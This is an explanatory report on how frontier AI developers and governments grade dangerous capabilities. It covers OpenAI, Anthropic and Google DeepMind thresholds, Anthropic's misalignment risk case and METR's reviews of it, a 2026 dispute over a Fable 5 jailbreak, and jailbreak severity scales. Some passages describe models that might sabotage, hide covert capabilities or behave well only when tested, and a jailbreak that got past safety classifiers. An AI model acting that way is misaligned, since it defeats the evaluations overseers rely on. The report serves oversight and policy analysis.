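*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal from November, would give the government a public scale. The Washington Sun hosts the document, which names no author or issuing organisation. The proposal is separate from the six principles for AI governance that Senator Maria Cantwell set out in October, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026).

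According to the proposal, AI has "no common measuring stick". NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would agree on hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months.

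Federal examiners would then work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to the models and facilities. They would check during development whether each model's safeguards matched its level. Bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors already work this way. An examiner on site could see the logs that California's Office of Emergency Services cannot, which would make it much harder for a company to hide a doubtful classification.

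The proposal bases its scale on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. The nuclear categories depend largely on how much radioactive material a building holds, which inspectors can measure, and how far the effects of an accident could reach. Nobody has a comparable measure of a model's ability to help with a cyberattack, and test results can change when testers give the same model better tools or more time. The biosafety levels may be a closer match, because they rely on expert judgement about each organism and how a laboratory works with it. The agencies would need to make many such judgements in six months and revise them as models improved.

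The proposal limits the examiners to national security and expressly excludes content moderation and business decisions. An examiner stationed at the dosage company for all twelve weeks would have had no reason to look at the wrong answers.

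## Where do frontier AI companies draw their lines, and who inside them decides?

The biggest AI companies already grade their own models, much as that proposal would have the government do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that names a few dangerous abilities, sets capability thresholds for them, and describes what the company will do when a model reaches one. The grading normally happens before release, so the companies are rating what a model could enable, not what it has done. The thresholds are therefore more like the FDA's device classes than its recall classes.

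### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals only with "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it set the bar this high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms. It tracks an ability closely if the risk meets five criteria:

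1. Plausible: there is an identifiable way for the ability to lead to severe harm.
2. Measurable: tests can follow how close a model is to enabling that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could reach the numbers above.
4. Net new: nobody could have caused the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to put it right.

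The tracked list covers three abilities, and a risk can be left off it for reasons other than severity. Nuclear weapons, for example, are in a secondary group for further research, partly because nobody can fully study their development without access to classified information.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in April 2025, arguing that it did not fit the definition of severe harm and that many of the remedies lay with society as a whole. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called this argument "entirely unpersuasive". He pointed out that the framework's first version had a Critical threshold for content that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. A model that persuasive could clearly do a great deal of damage, though it would be hard to estimate how many deaths or how much financial loss it had caused.

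Each tracked ability has two thresholds:

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives somebody with basic training real help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
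| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by cutting the time for a generation of progress to a fifth of what it took in 2024, for several months |

Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified what those safeguards are. OpenAI dropped the earlier Low and Medium levels because they played no part in its decisions.

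The tests start with automated evaluations, each with a preset score that suggests a model may have reached a threshold. OpenAI tries to measure what a determined attacker could get out of the model, so it tests a version that hardly ever refuses and gives it the best available tools. It treats the result as a lower bound, because someone may later find a way to get more out of the same model. If the scores are worrying or unclear, the company can bring in experts to probe the model or commission laboratory studies. The final judgement is "holistic" and does not depend on a score alone.

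### Astra and the Critical threshold

In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply the Critical threshold to Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded from expert assessments and a few days of tests that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. It announced this conclusion the next day. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and set up monitors to watch the model's reasoning and actions during training and testing.

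OpenAI did not halt development, and wrote that it was taking these steps so that "further development of this model happens safely and securely". OpenAI says elsewhere that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, which weakens the possible defence that failing to rule out a threshold is different from reaching it. If it applied that practice to Astra, the instruction to halt would hold until the company had specified its safeguards for Critical models. The announcement lists several new controls but does not describe them as those safeguards. OpenAI has since released models under the Astra name.

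The announcement still gave the public information that no law would clearly have required, since nobody had been hurt and nothing had escaped. It also shows how much can depend on a phrase such as "cannot rule out" when the same company writes and interprets the rule.

### OpenAI's second definition

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet its obligations under California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer framework sets a much lower bar for severe harm than the Preparedness Framework does. Its definition includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses.

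The threshold for deaths is therefore at least 40 times lower than in the Preparedness Framework, and the threshold for financial losses is at least 200 times lower. If an AI system contributed to a cyberattack that killed 200 people and cost $5 billion, OpenAI would count it as severe harm under these lower thresholds but not under the Preparedness Framework. The company acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. The difference is sensible because one document has to follow the law and the other reflects what OpenAI itself considers most important, but it means that an employee who calls a risk severe has to say which document they mean.

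OpenAI's wording also differs slightly from California's. It covers only deaths, while the law counts deaths and serious injuries together. An incident that killed 40 people and gravely injured 40 others would meet the legal number but not OpenAI's, although the company gives its figure as one example of severe harm, not as a limit.

The newer framework grades cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control in three tiers. Tier 1 for weapons covers little more help than a search engine could provide. Tiers 2 and 3 for biological and chemical weapons repeat the older document's High and Critical thresholds almost word for word, and the cyber tiers are also very close. The two documents therefore link nearly the same abilities to very different amounts of harm. A fourth category, harmful manipulation, has no tiers. OpenAI calls its approach there "exploratory" and says that monitoring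 after release may work better than testing a model beforehand.

Actual failures go through a separate AI Safety Incident Response Plan. A case can begin with automated monitoring, an employee, a support ticket, a regulator or the press. Staff then use the plan to decide whether the event is an AI safety incident and how severe it is, and alert the relevant teams. The framework does not set out the plan's severity levels, so outsiders cannot compare them with other scales.

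### Anthropic's move away from fixed levels

Until it rewrote its policy in February 2026, Anthropic used numbered AI Safety Levels, each with required safeguards. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July and keeps the numbered levels only to describe safeguards the company already has. For future models, it calls for a strong argument that the risk is low.

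Anthropic says a list of controls written years in advance proved too rigid. It also says one company cannot make the world safe by stopping, because the companies with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Anthropic (2026) had also reported a practical problem in February, when it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

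The policy now has thresholds for four kinds of threat:

- helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons
- replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones, with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse
- sabotage by a misaligned AI system, one that pursues goals its designers did not intend, in a setting where people rely on it heavily
- automating research in fields where rapid progress could upset international security, with AI research as the test case for now

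The research threshold is the most precisely defined, and Anthropic has had to revise it repeatedly. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if effective scale normally grows ninefold each year, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) at the doubled rate.

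In the July revision, Anthropic decided that its threshold is not crossed if AI tools make research far faster than it would otherwise be, but other factors slow it down enough to keep overall progress constant. The threshold is meant to detect AI progress that accelerates itself. This is a reasonable definition of a runaway process, but it means that a company could depend on AI for most of its research without crossing the threshold.

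For each threat, the policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if other companies don't. It commits to delaying development in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained. That commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

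### How the August Risk Report reaches "low"

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that rates each threat in words. The second report appeared on 14 August 2026 and covered the period to 15 July. For misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds its case from eight claims:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
2. The expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about is low.
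3. Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally, and that nobody has detected, is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from undetected severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low.
5. Safeguards would be likely to prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment or from the kind that depends on context.
6. They would be somewhat likely to prevent one from undetected general misalignment.
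7. The analysis of possible threats is sufficient.
8. The risk that somebody deliberately built misalignment into a model is low.

If a model had severe hidden misalignment in all its behaviour, the safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Reassurance about that case must come mostly from the claims that the models can't do much in secret and that such misalignment is very unlikely.

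Anthropic bases its judgement that hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" on four kinds of evidence, none of which it considers enough for that rating alone. In its view, experience with earlier models and the results of alignment tests each make hidden misalignment "unlikely". Experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, and a review of how Anthropic trained these particular models, each make it "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate pieces of evidence can support a strong conclusion, but only if they would not all fail for the same reason.

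If two checks each miss a misaligned model one time in five, and their failures are unrelated, both will miss it one time in 25. But a model that can detect when it is being tested, and behaves well then, may pass both checks, in which case the second adds almost nothing. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations, along with the chance that models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which is not fully independent because Claude is the subject of the assessment.

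The rating of "low" was up from "very low" in February, although Anthropic thought the evidence could still plausibly support the earlier rating. According to ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its ratings for two of the four threats, neither of them above "low". The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but Anthropic was less confident in it because the models had reached the top of its best tests, and a test can't distinguish between models once most of them get nearly full marks.

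The other increase, for known chemical and biological weapons, followed a safeguard failure. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters meant to stop models helping with biological weapons were missing from contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web considered this more serious than the change in the misalignment rating, which had received most of the press coverage. Contractors are a smaller group than the public, and more is known about them, so a low rating may well be right. But Anthropic did not know about the gap when it rated the risk in February, which suggests how much these ratings depend on safeguards working as the company believes they do.

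Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* highlights another disclosure, of a case in which AI agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring or restrictions. This bears directly on claim 5 because safeguards cannot stop activity that nobody monitors.

### METR's reviews

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on some examples that Anthropic had withheld from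 the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

Of the eight claims, METR mostly accepted the first and doubted much of the rest. That is enough to support a rating of low for the models of July 2026, but the support will weaken as models become more capable, because it depends on what they cannot do. Anthropic's policy allows an early case to rely heavily on such limits, and expects later cases to rely on monitoring, restrictions and evidence about the models' behaviour instead. METR's review implies that those safeguards and evidence are not ready.

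The reviewers had seen little beyond the internal version of the report, and they described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it did neither.

In May, METR (2026) found that the February report had not adequately supported its rating of the threat from automated research. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. The two November findings are compatible because the threshold concerns what a model can do, while the rating concerns how likely a catastrophe is once everything else is taken into account.

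METR had access to extensive private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but it could publish much less of what it saw. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. The public therefore has a better-informed opinion from METR than it had from the October review, but fewer ways to check it. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so another reviewer might have read it differently.

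### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, they cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the acceleration of AI research. The company takes a more tentative approach to models that might reason their way around human control. A model reaches the level for weapons, for instance, if the help it gives people with modest resources adds expected harm on a severe scale. The framework does not define "severe" by a number of deaths or dollars.

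The company runs early warning tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches a level. If a model reaches one, staff prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal governance body must accept it before general release. The company requires the same process before large internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research, because such models could be dangerous even if no one outside Google uses them.

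Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation, but OpenAI has none in either of its frameworks. Both companies would presumably agree that a model able to change people's beliefs on a large scale could do serious harm, but they differ over whether anyone can usefully measure that ability before release.

### Who has the last word

In all three companies, employees do most of the testing and the final decision stays inside the organisation:

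| Company | Who tests | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own staff, sometimes with outside testers | The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders | The CEO or a person the CEO designates | The board, whose Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions |
| Anthropic | Its own specialists, with outside tests where appropriate | The same specialists, who draft the Risk Report and collect comments | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve some reports; otherwise they are told after the decision |
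| Google DeepMind | Its own staff, sometimes with outside experts | Staff who prepare the safety case | An internal governance body | Its parent company |

OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and chair of its Safety Advisory Group, and members serve for one year at a time. The leadership can also make decisions without the group, which has no power to "filibuster" them. A CEO who wanted to release a model against the group's advice would therefore need only for the board not to object. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary has its own oversight role for the models it covers under EU rules.

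Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders with no financial stake in the company, elects some of its directors. The policy requires the trust and the board to approve a Risk Report only if a major part of the case for going ahead is that competitors' models already pose much the same danger. The trust can also ask for an outside review at any time, and must approve the choice of reviewer. Employees are also a useful check, though they can only object. At least 200 of them see the report without redactions, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously.

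Anthropic's rules require an outside review only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and important information has been redacted from the public report. Anthropic itself decides whether the model has crossed that threshold. METR has reviewed parts of both reports, so Anthropic has so far allowed more scrutiny than its rules require. A less confident company, or Anthropic in a worse year, could allow less scrutiny and still follow the same rules.

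### The case for judgement, and the case against

Critics object that the frameworks let the people who want to release a model decide how much safety is enough. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the second version is clearer than the first but "isn't much of a commitment", because it does not say how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk, so two executives could disagree about whether a one in a hundred chance of failure is acceptable without either breaking the rule.

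Critics of Anthropic mostly object to what it gave up. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts a complaint by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that the new policy abandons the company's unilateral commitments to slow or stop if it cannot provide enough assurance about risk. Calvin also objected that Anthropic, like OpenAI, now has a separate framework for legal compliance, which in his view puts no binding limits on how the company uses models internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, replied that both changes were necessary for flexibility. He also argued that a company at the frontier has far more influence over the rest of the industry, and listed safety measures that had cost Anthropic money.

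The companies have good technical reasons for wanting some discretion. Tests go out of date quickly, and one written two years ago may miss a new danger or flag something harmless. When Anthropic stopped prescribing its tests in 2024, it said the most accurate ones changed too often for its board to approve each in advance. A strict rule can also be wrong in ways nobody foresaw, as happened with the research threshold.

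Competition is a weaker reason, although both companies give it weight. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first confirm this rigorously, announce the change publicly, judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and remain more protective than the other company. This exception might prevent a pointless sacrifice, but OpenAI benefits from relaxing its safeguards and also decides whether the conditions are met.

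Expert judgement can come from someone other than the developer, as it does with the FDA's recall classes. Anthropic says in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide whose safety arguments are adequate, since developers may have very different ideas of a good one. Until a third party has that power, Anthropic's CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer will make the decision.

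### "Severe" and "catastrophic" in deaths and dollars

The same two words cover harms of hugely different sizes:

| Where the word appears | Word | Deaths or injuries | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Severe | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Severe | More than 50 deaths in one incident | $1 billion |
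| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Catastrophic | No number; examples are threats to human existence and the destabilisation of global systems | No number |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Severe | No number | No number |
| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic | More than 50 dead or seriously injured in one incident | More than $1 billion |
| MIT tracker, level 4 | Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
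| MIT tracker, level 5 | Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to human existence | $100 billion and above |
| CSET's first taxonomy | Severe | A few deaths or grave injuries | No number |

Suppose a model that can run cyberattacks by itself disables a group of hospitals, killing 60 people and costing $2 billion. California could class this as a catastrophe. It would be severe under OpenAI's newer framework but less than severe under its older one. The MIT tracker would rate the deaths 3 ("Substantial") and the financial loss 4 ("Severe"). Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning, and 60 deaths would be unlikely to qualify. In the EU, one of those deaths would be enough to make this a serious incident.

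Even within one definition, the thresholds for lives and money can represent different levels of severity. If "thousands" means 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion, OpenAI's older definition equates one casualty with $100 million. California's equates one with $20 million. Probably nobody chose these ratios deliberately, but the thresholds affect which risks qualify. On the MIT scale, OpenAI's threshold for deaths is at level 4 and its threshold for money at level 5.

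A high bar for "severe" harm can make sense in a framework for deciding when to stop building something. If OpenAI halted development over every ability that might lead to one death, it could hardly release anything. But the word can mislead readers who assume it means the same thing in other documents. A company can truthfully report that a model poses no risk of severe harm, by its own definition, even if the model could cause a disaster that would be major news for weeks.

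### The dosage failure inside the companies

The dosage failure would not reach a threshold at any of the three companies, because it involves no dangerous ability. Two hospital stays are far below the thousands that OpenAI's threshold requires, and even 240 deaths would not be enough. A filter that blocks excessive doses would also make the problem remediable. Anthropic's Risk Report could omit the episode, because the company's policy leaves harms short of catastrophe to other parts of the company.

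If the assistant's maker had an incident plan like OpenAI's, the company could rate the failure's severity. A patient's relative might complain to customer support, which could pass the complaint to the staff who handle AI safety incidents. Those staff would use the logs to choose a severity level, which the patients would probably never learn.

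## What happens when a company and a government disagree about severity?

A company's own rating of a failure usually stands, because few outsiders know about the failure and even fewer can act on it. In June 2026, however, the US government rejected Anthropic's rating of a jailbreak, and within hours the company had switched off its two newest models. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor, officials considered it a threat to national security, and they had no agreed scale for settling the question.

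### From release to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was released to the public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations, to use in defending computer systems. A bad enough jailbreak of Fable 5 could therefore give anyone the abilities Anthropic had reserved for that group.

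Researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic, found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems* reports that Amazon told Anthropic first. Amazon took its report to the administration on Thursday night. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times and that nobody had objected.

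Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. According to an Anthropic source, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

The order was an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls its use for AI models unprecedented. Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone. In the letter, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, threatened civil and criminal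 penalties but gave no reason for the restrictions, according to the Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

### What each side knew

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, Anthropic wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". A narrow jailbreak unlocks something specific, rather than the wide range of dangerous behaviour that a universal one unlocks. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which Fable 5 identified a few minor software flaws that were already known, and it had found that other public models could identify them too. Anthropic argued that hardly anyone could release a new model if the government held every company to this standard.

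David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the administration's account the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had reported the jailbreak. He said the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. New Kerala (2026) quotes his reply to Anthropic's claim that the jailbreak wasn't serious: "That is not what the trusted partner and the USG believe." Sacks also said that Anthropic itself had promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon that needed regulation.

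Officials may have known more than they said in public. According to AInauten's *The White House Wants Anthropic to Block All Jailbreaks*, WIRED reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had concluded that Fable 5's safeguards could be disabled, which would expose restricted Mythos abilities in chemistry and biology as well as cybersecurity. If the NSA was right, Fable 5 had a much bigger problem than Amazon's demonstration suggested. Semafor reported that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic told Semafor that officials hadn't mentioned this suspicion in their conversations about the jailbreak.

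Katie Moussouris, a security expert who co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software flaws, appears to have been the only outside expert who had read the Amazon report at the time. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers tested the models on code with publicly known flaws and on code in which they had planted flaws. She thought the results showed ordinary defensive work and came nowhere near justifying the order. Anthropic had chosen to show her the report, but she also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee and had her own reputation to protect.

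The two sides were partly rating different things. Anthropic rated what the jailbreak had produced, which weaker models could also produce. Officials were more concerned about what might get through if the barrier between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 failed. One official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set.

Amazon's demonstration could not show which of these views was right. Its tasks were easy enough for weaker models, so success on them revealed little about whether the technique would work on harder ones. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Mowshowitz proposed a more informative experiment. Testers would take real, unpatched code in which Mythos had found and exploited a flaw that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could not. Someone who didn't know where the flaw was would then try to exploit the code with the jailbroken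 Fable 5, while others tried with the two weaker models. If Fable 5 did no better, the jailbreak had not unlocked what made Mythos dangerous, at least for that kind of task.

A few scales for jailbreaks already existed. 0din's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)*, for example, scores jailbreaks numerically and is modeled on CVSS. Neither Anthropic nor the government had agreed to use any of these scales, and the White House's voluntary review of new models was not yet ready.

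### How the government lifted the order

By 18 June the two sides were working on common benchmarks for future cases, according to a Politico report summarised in Shopifreaks' *Anthropic and the White House move from standoff* (2026). The benchmarks would cover how far someone had bypassed the safeguards, which abilities this exposed and the real-world consequences. On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, but the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

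Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Moussouris had warned that any attempt to remove the behaviour would make the model worse for defenders, and the extra refusals suggest she was at least partly right.

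Anthropic had also finished its own tests by then. It now acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Its statement of 12 June had not mentioned this case. All eight other models Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

Lifting the controls did not establish who had been right about severity. Lutnick based the decision on an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. That wording could equally describe the risks after a serious jailbreak that Anthropic had since fixed or after a minor one. DW describes a letter, seen by Reuters, that linked the decision to Anthropic's promises to look for security risks and address them.

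In July, members of Congress questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, about the order. S&P Global (2026) reports that he denied the order was "based on a phone call" and said the government had evaluated the risks. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said this was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the versions of the safeguards from before and after the fix and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

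Kessler also confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the order. An export licence application goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but an is-informed letter does not need their approval. The commerce secretary could therefore act on his department's view of the severity without needing anyone else in government to agree.

### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July, as Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It had worked on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A rater scores a jailbreak on four axes:

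| Axis | What the rater decides | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Widely available tools can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | A single software flaw | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
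| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted person is keeping it secret | Already public |

The sum gives a provisional level, from CJS-0 (None) through Low, Medium and High to CJS-4 (Critical). If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 and that rating is final. Otherwise, raters may raise the provisional level but not lower it. Anthropic lists possible reasons to raise it, including that nobody can fix the jailbreak soon or that it has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software.

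The first two axes concern the size of the harm, and the last two mostly concern its likelihood. A CJS level is therefore closer to a risk rating than a severity rating, despite its name. It can also change suddenly, because a secret technique gets the full score for discoverability as soon as someone posts it online.

### How a jailbreak becomes less severe

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. It assumes that no other tool could have found the flaw at the time, so a jailbreak that got an AI model to find it that month would have been fairly severe. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell and the capability gain would be zero.

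Comparing a model with others already available is a sensible way to decide whether fixing it would make anybody safer. The jailbreak that Amazon reported would score zero or close to it for capability gain, since eight other models could produce the most worrying result. The scale therefore supports Anthropic's side of the dispute, as might be expected, since Anthropic wrote it a few weeks afterward. That doesn't make the reasoning wrong, but an official who disagreed with Anthropic in June would have had little reason to accept the scale as neutral.

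Rating each jailbreak against other companies' models can also make a shared weakness look minor. Suppose five companies each release a model that can be jailbroken to help with the same attack. Each company can truthfully rate its own jailbreak CJS-0, because the attacker could use any of the other four models. By this measure, no company has a severe jailbreak to fix, even though the attack is easier than when only one model could help.

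### What the sum can and cannot show

Anthropic intends the levels to be exponential, with each "several times more serious than the last". Adding scores can produce such a scale if every point multiplies the harm by the same amount. If each point doubled the harm, a jailbreak with 9 points would be four times as bad as one with 7, and if each level spanned two points, it would be four times as serious as the level below.

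The axes are ordinal, however, so a point may be worth more on one axis than on another. Take two invented jailbreaks, and suppose for simplicity that all four axes run from 0 to 4:

| | Jailbreak A | Jailbreak B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 | 1 |
| Breadth | 1 | 2 |
| Ease of weaponization | 1 | 2 |
| Discoverability | 1 | 2 |
| Sum | 7 | 7 |
| Relative harm if every point doubles it | 128 | 128 |
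| Relative harm if a capability point multiplies it by 10 and other points double it | 80,000 | 640 |

Jailbreak A gives experts serious help and jailbreak B is only slightly useful, but both get 7 points. If each capability point multiplies the harm by ten, A is 125 times as bad. Moving the boundaries between levels would not separate them, because their points add up to the same sum.

The rule about zero capability gain also means that the level could jump from the bottom to near the top depending on whether the rater judges the gain to be "none" or "a little". A public technique that anybody can use for many kinds of attack, but that gives attackers nothing new, is CJS-0. If the rater decides that it helps them a little, it gets 1 point for capability gain and up to 12 for the other axes, for a total of up to 13 out of 16. Anthropic and the government were arguing about something close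 to this judgement.

Allowing raters to raise a level fixes some of this. A rater who thought 7 points was too low for jailbreak A could move it up. Nobody could move B down, however, so a rating that is too high would stay too high. That is probably the better error to allow, since companies have more reason to understate severity than to exaggerate it. Over time, though, the upper levels might fill with well-known techniques that are of little use to attackers, and a Critical rating would no longer help anyone decide what to fix first.

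Even the protection against low ratings is limited, because a company that wants a low rating can score the axes low from the start. Raising the level afterwards is a judgement call, and Anthropic's draft leaves open who would make it. Officials in June could have cited Moussouris's statement that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" as grounds for raising the level, though she took it as a reason to leave the model alone.

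Experts could place A above B directly if they ranked whole combinations of answers, as they did for CVSS version 4.0. That ranking would still give only an order, so they would need estimates of actual harm to claim that one level was several times worse than another.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) makes a different objection, that the four axes leave out where the model is running. A jailbreak of a customer service chatbot and the same jailbreak of a model that controls a company's servers would get the same score. As with CVSS, users would have to adjust the score for their own systems, and Resilient Cyber expects that most organisations won't bother.

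### The case for a government rater

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed another set of four axes while Fable 5 was still offline. In CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), they are:

- universality: whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, many in one field, or many across several fields
- depth: whether it works for a single exchange, a longer conversation, or an agent carrying out a long task
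- unlocks: how dangerous the released content or behaviour is, and whether people could already get it elsewhere
- diffusion: how many people could obtain or reproduce the jailbreak

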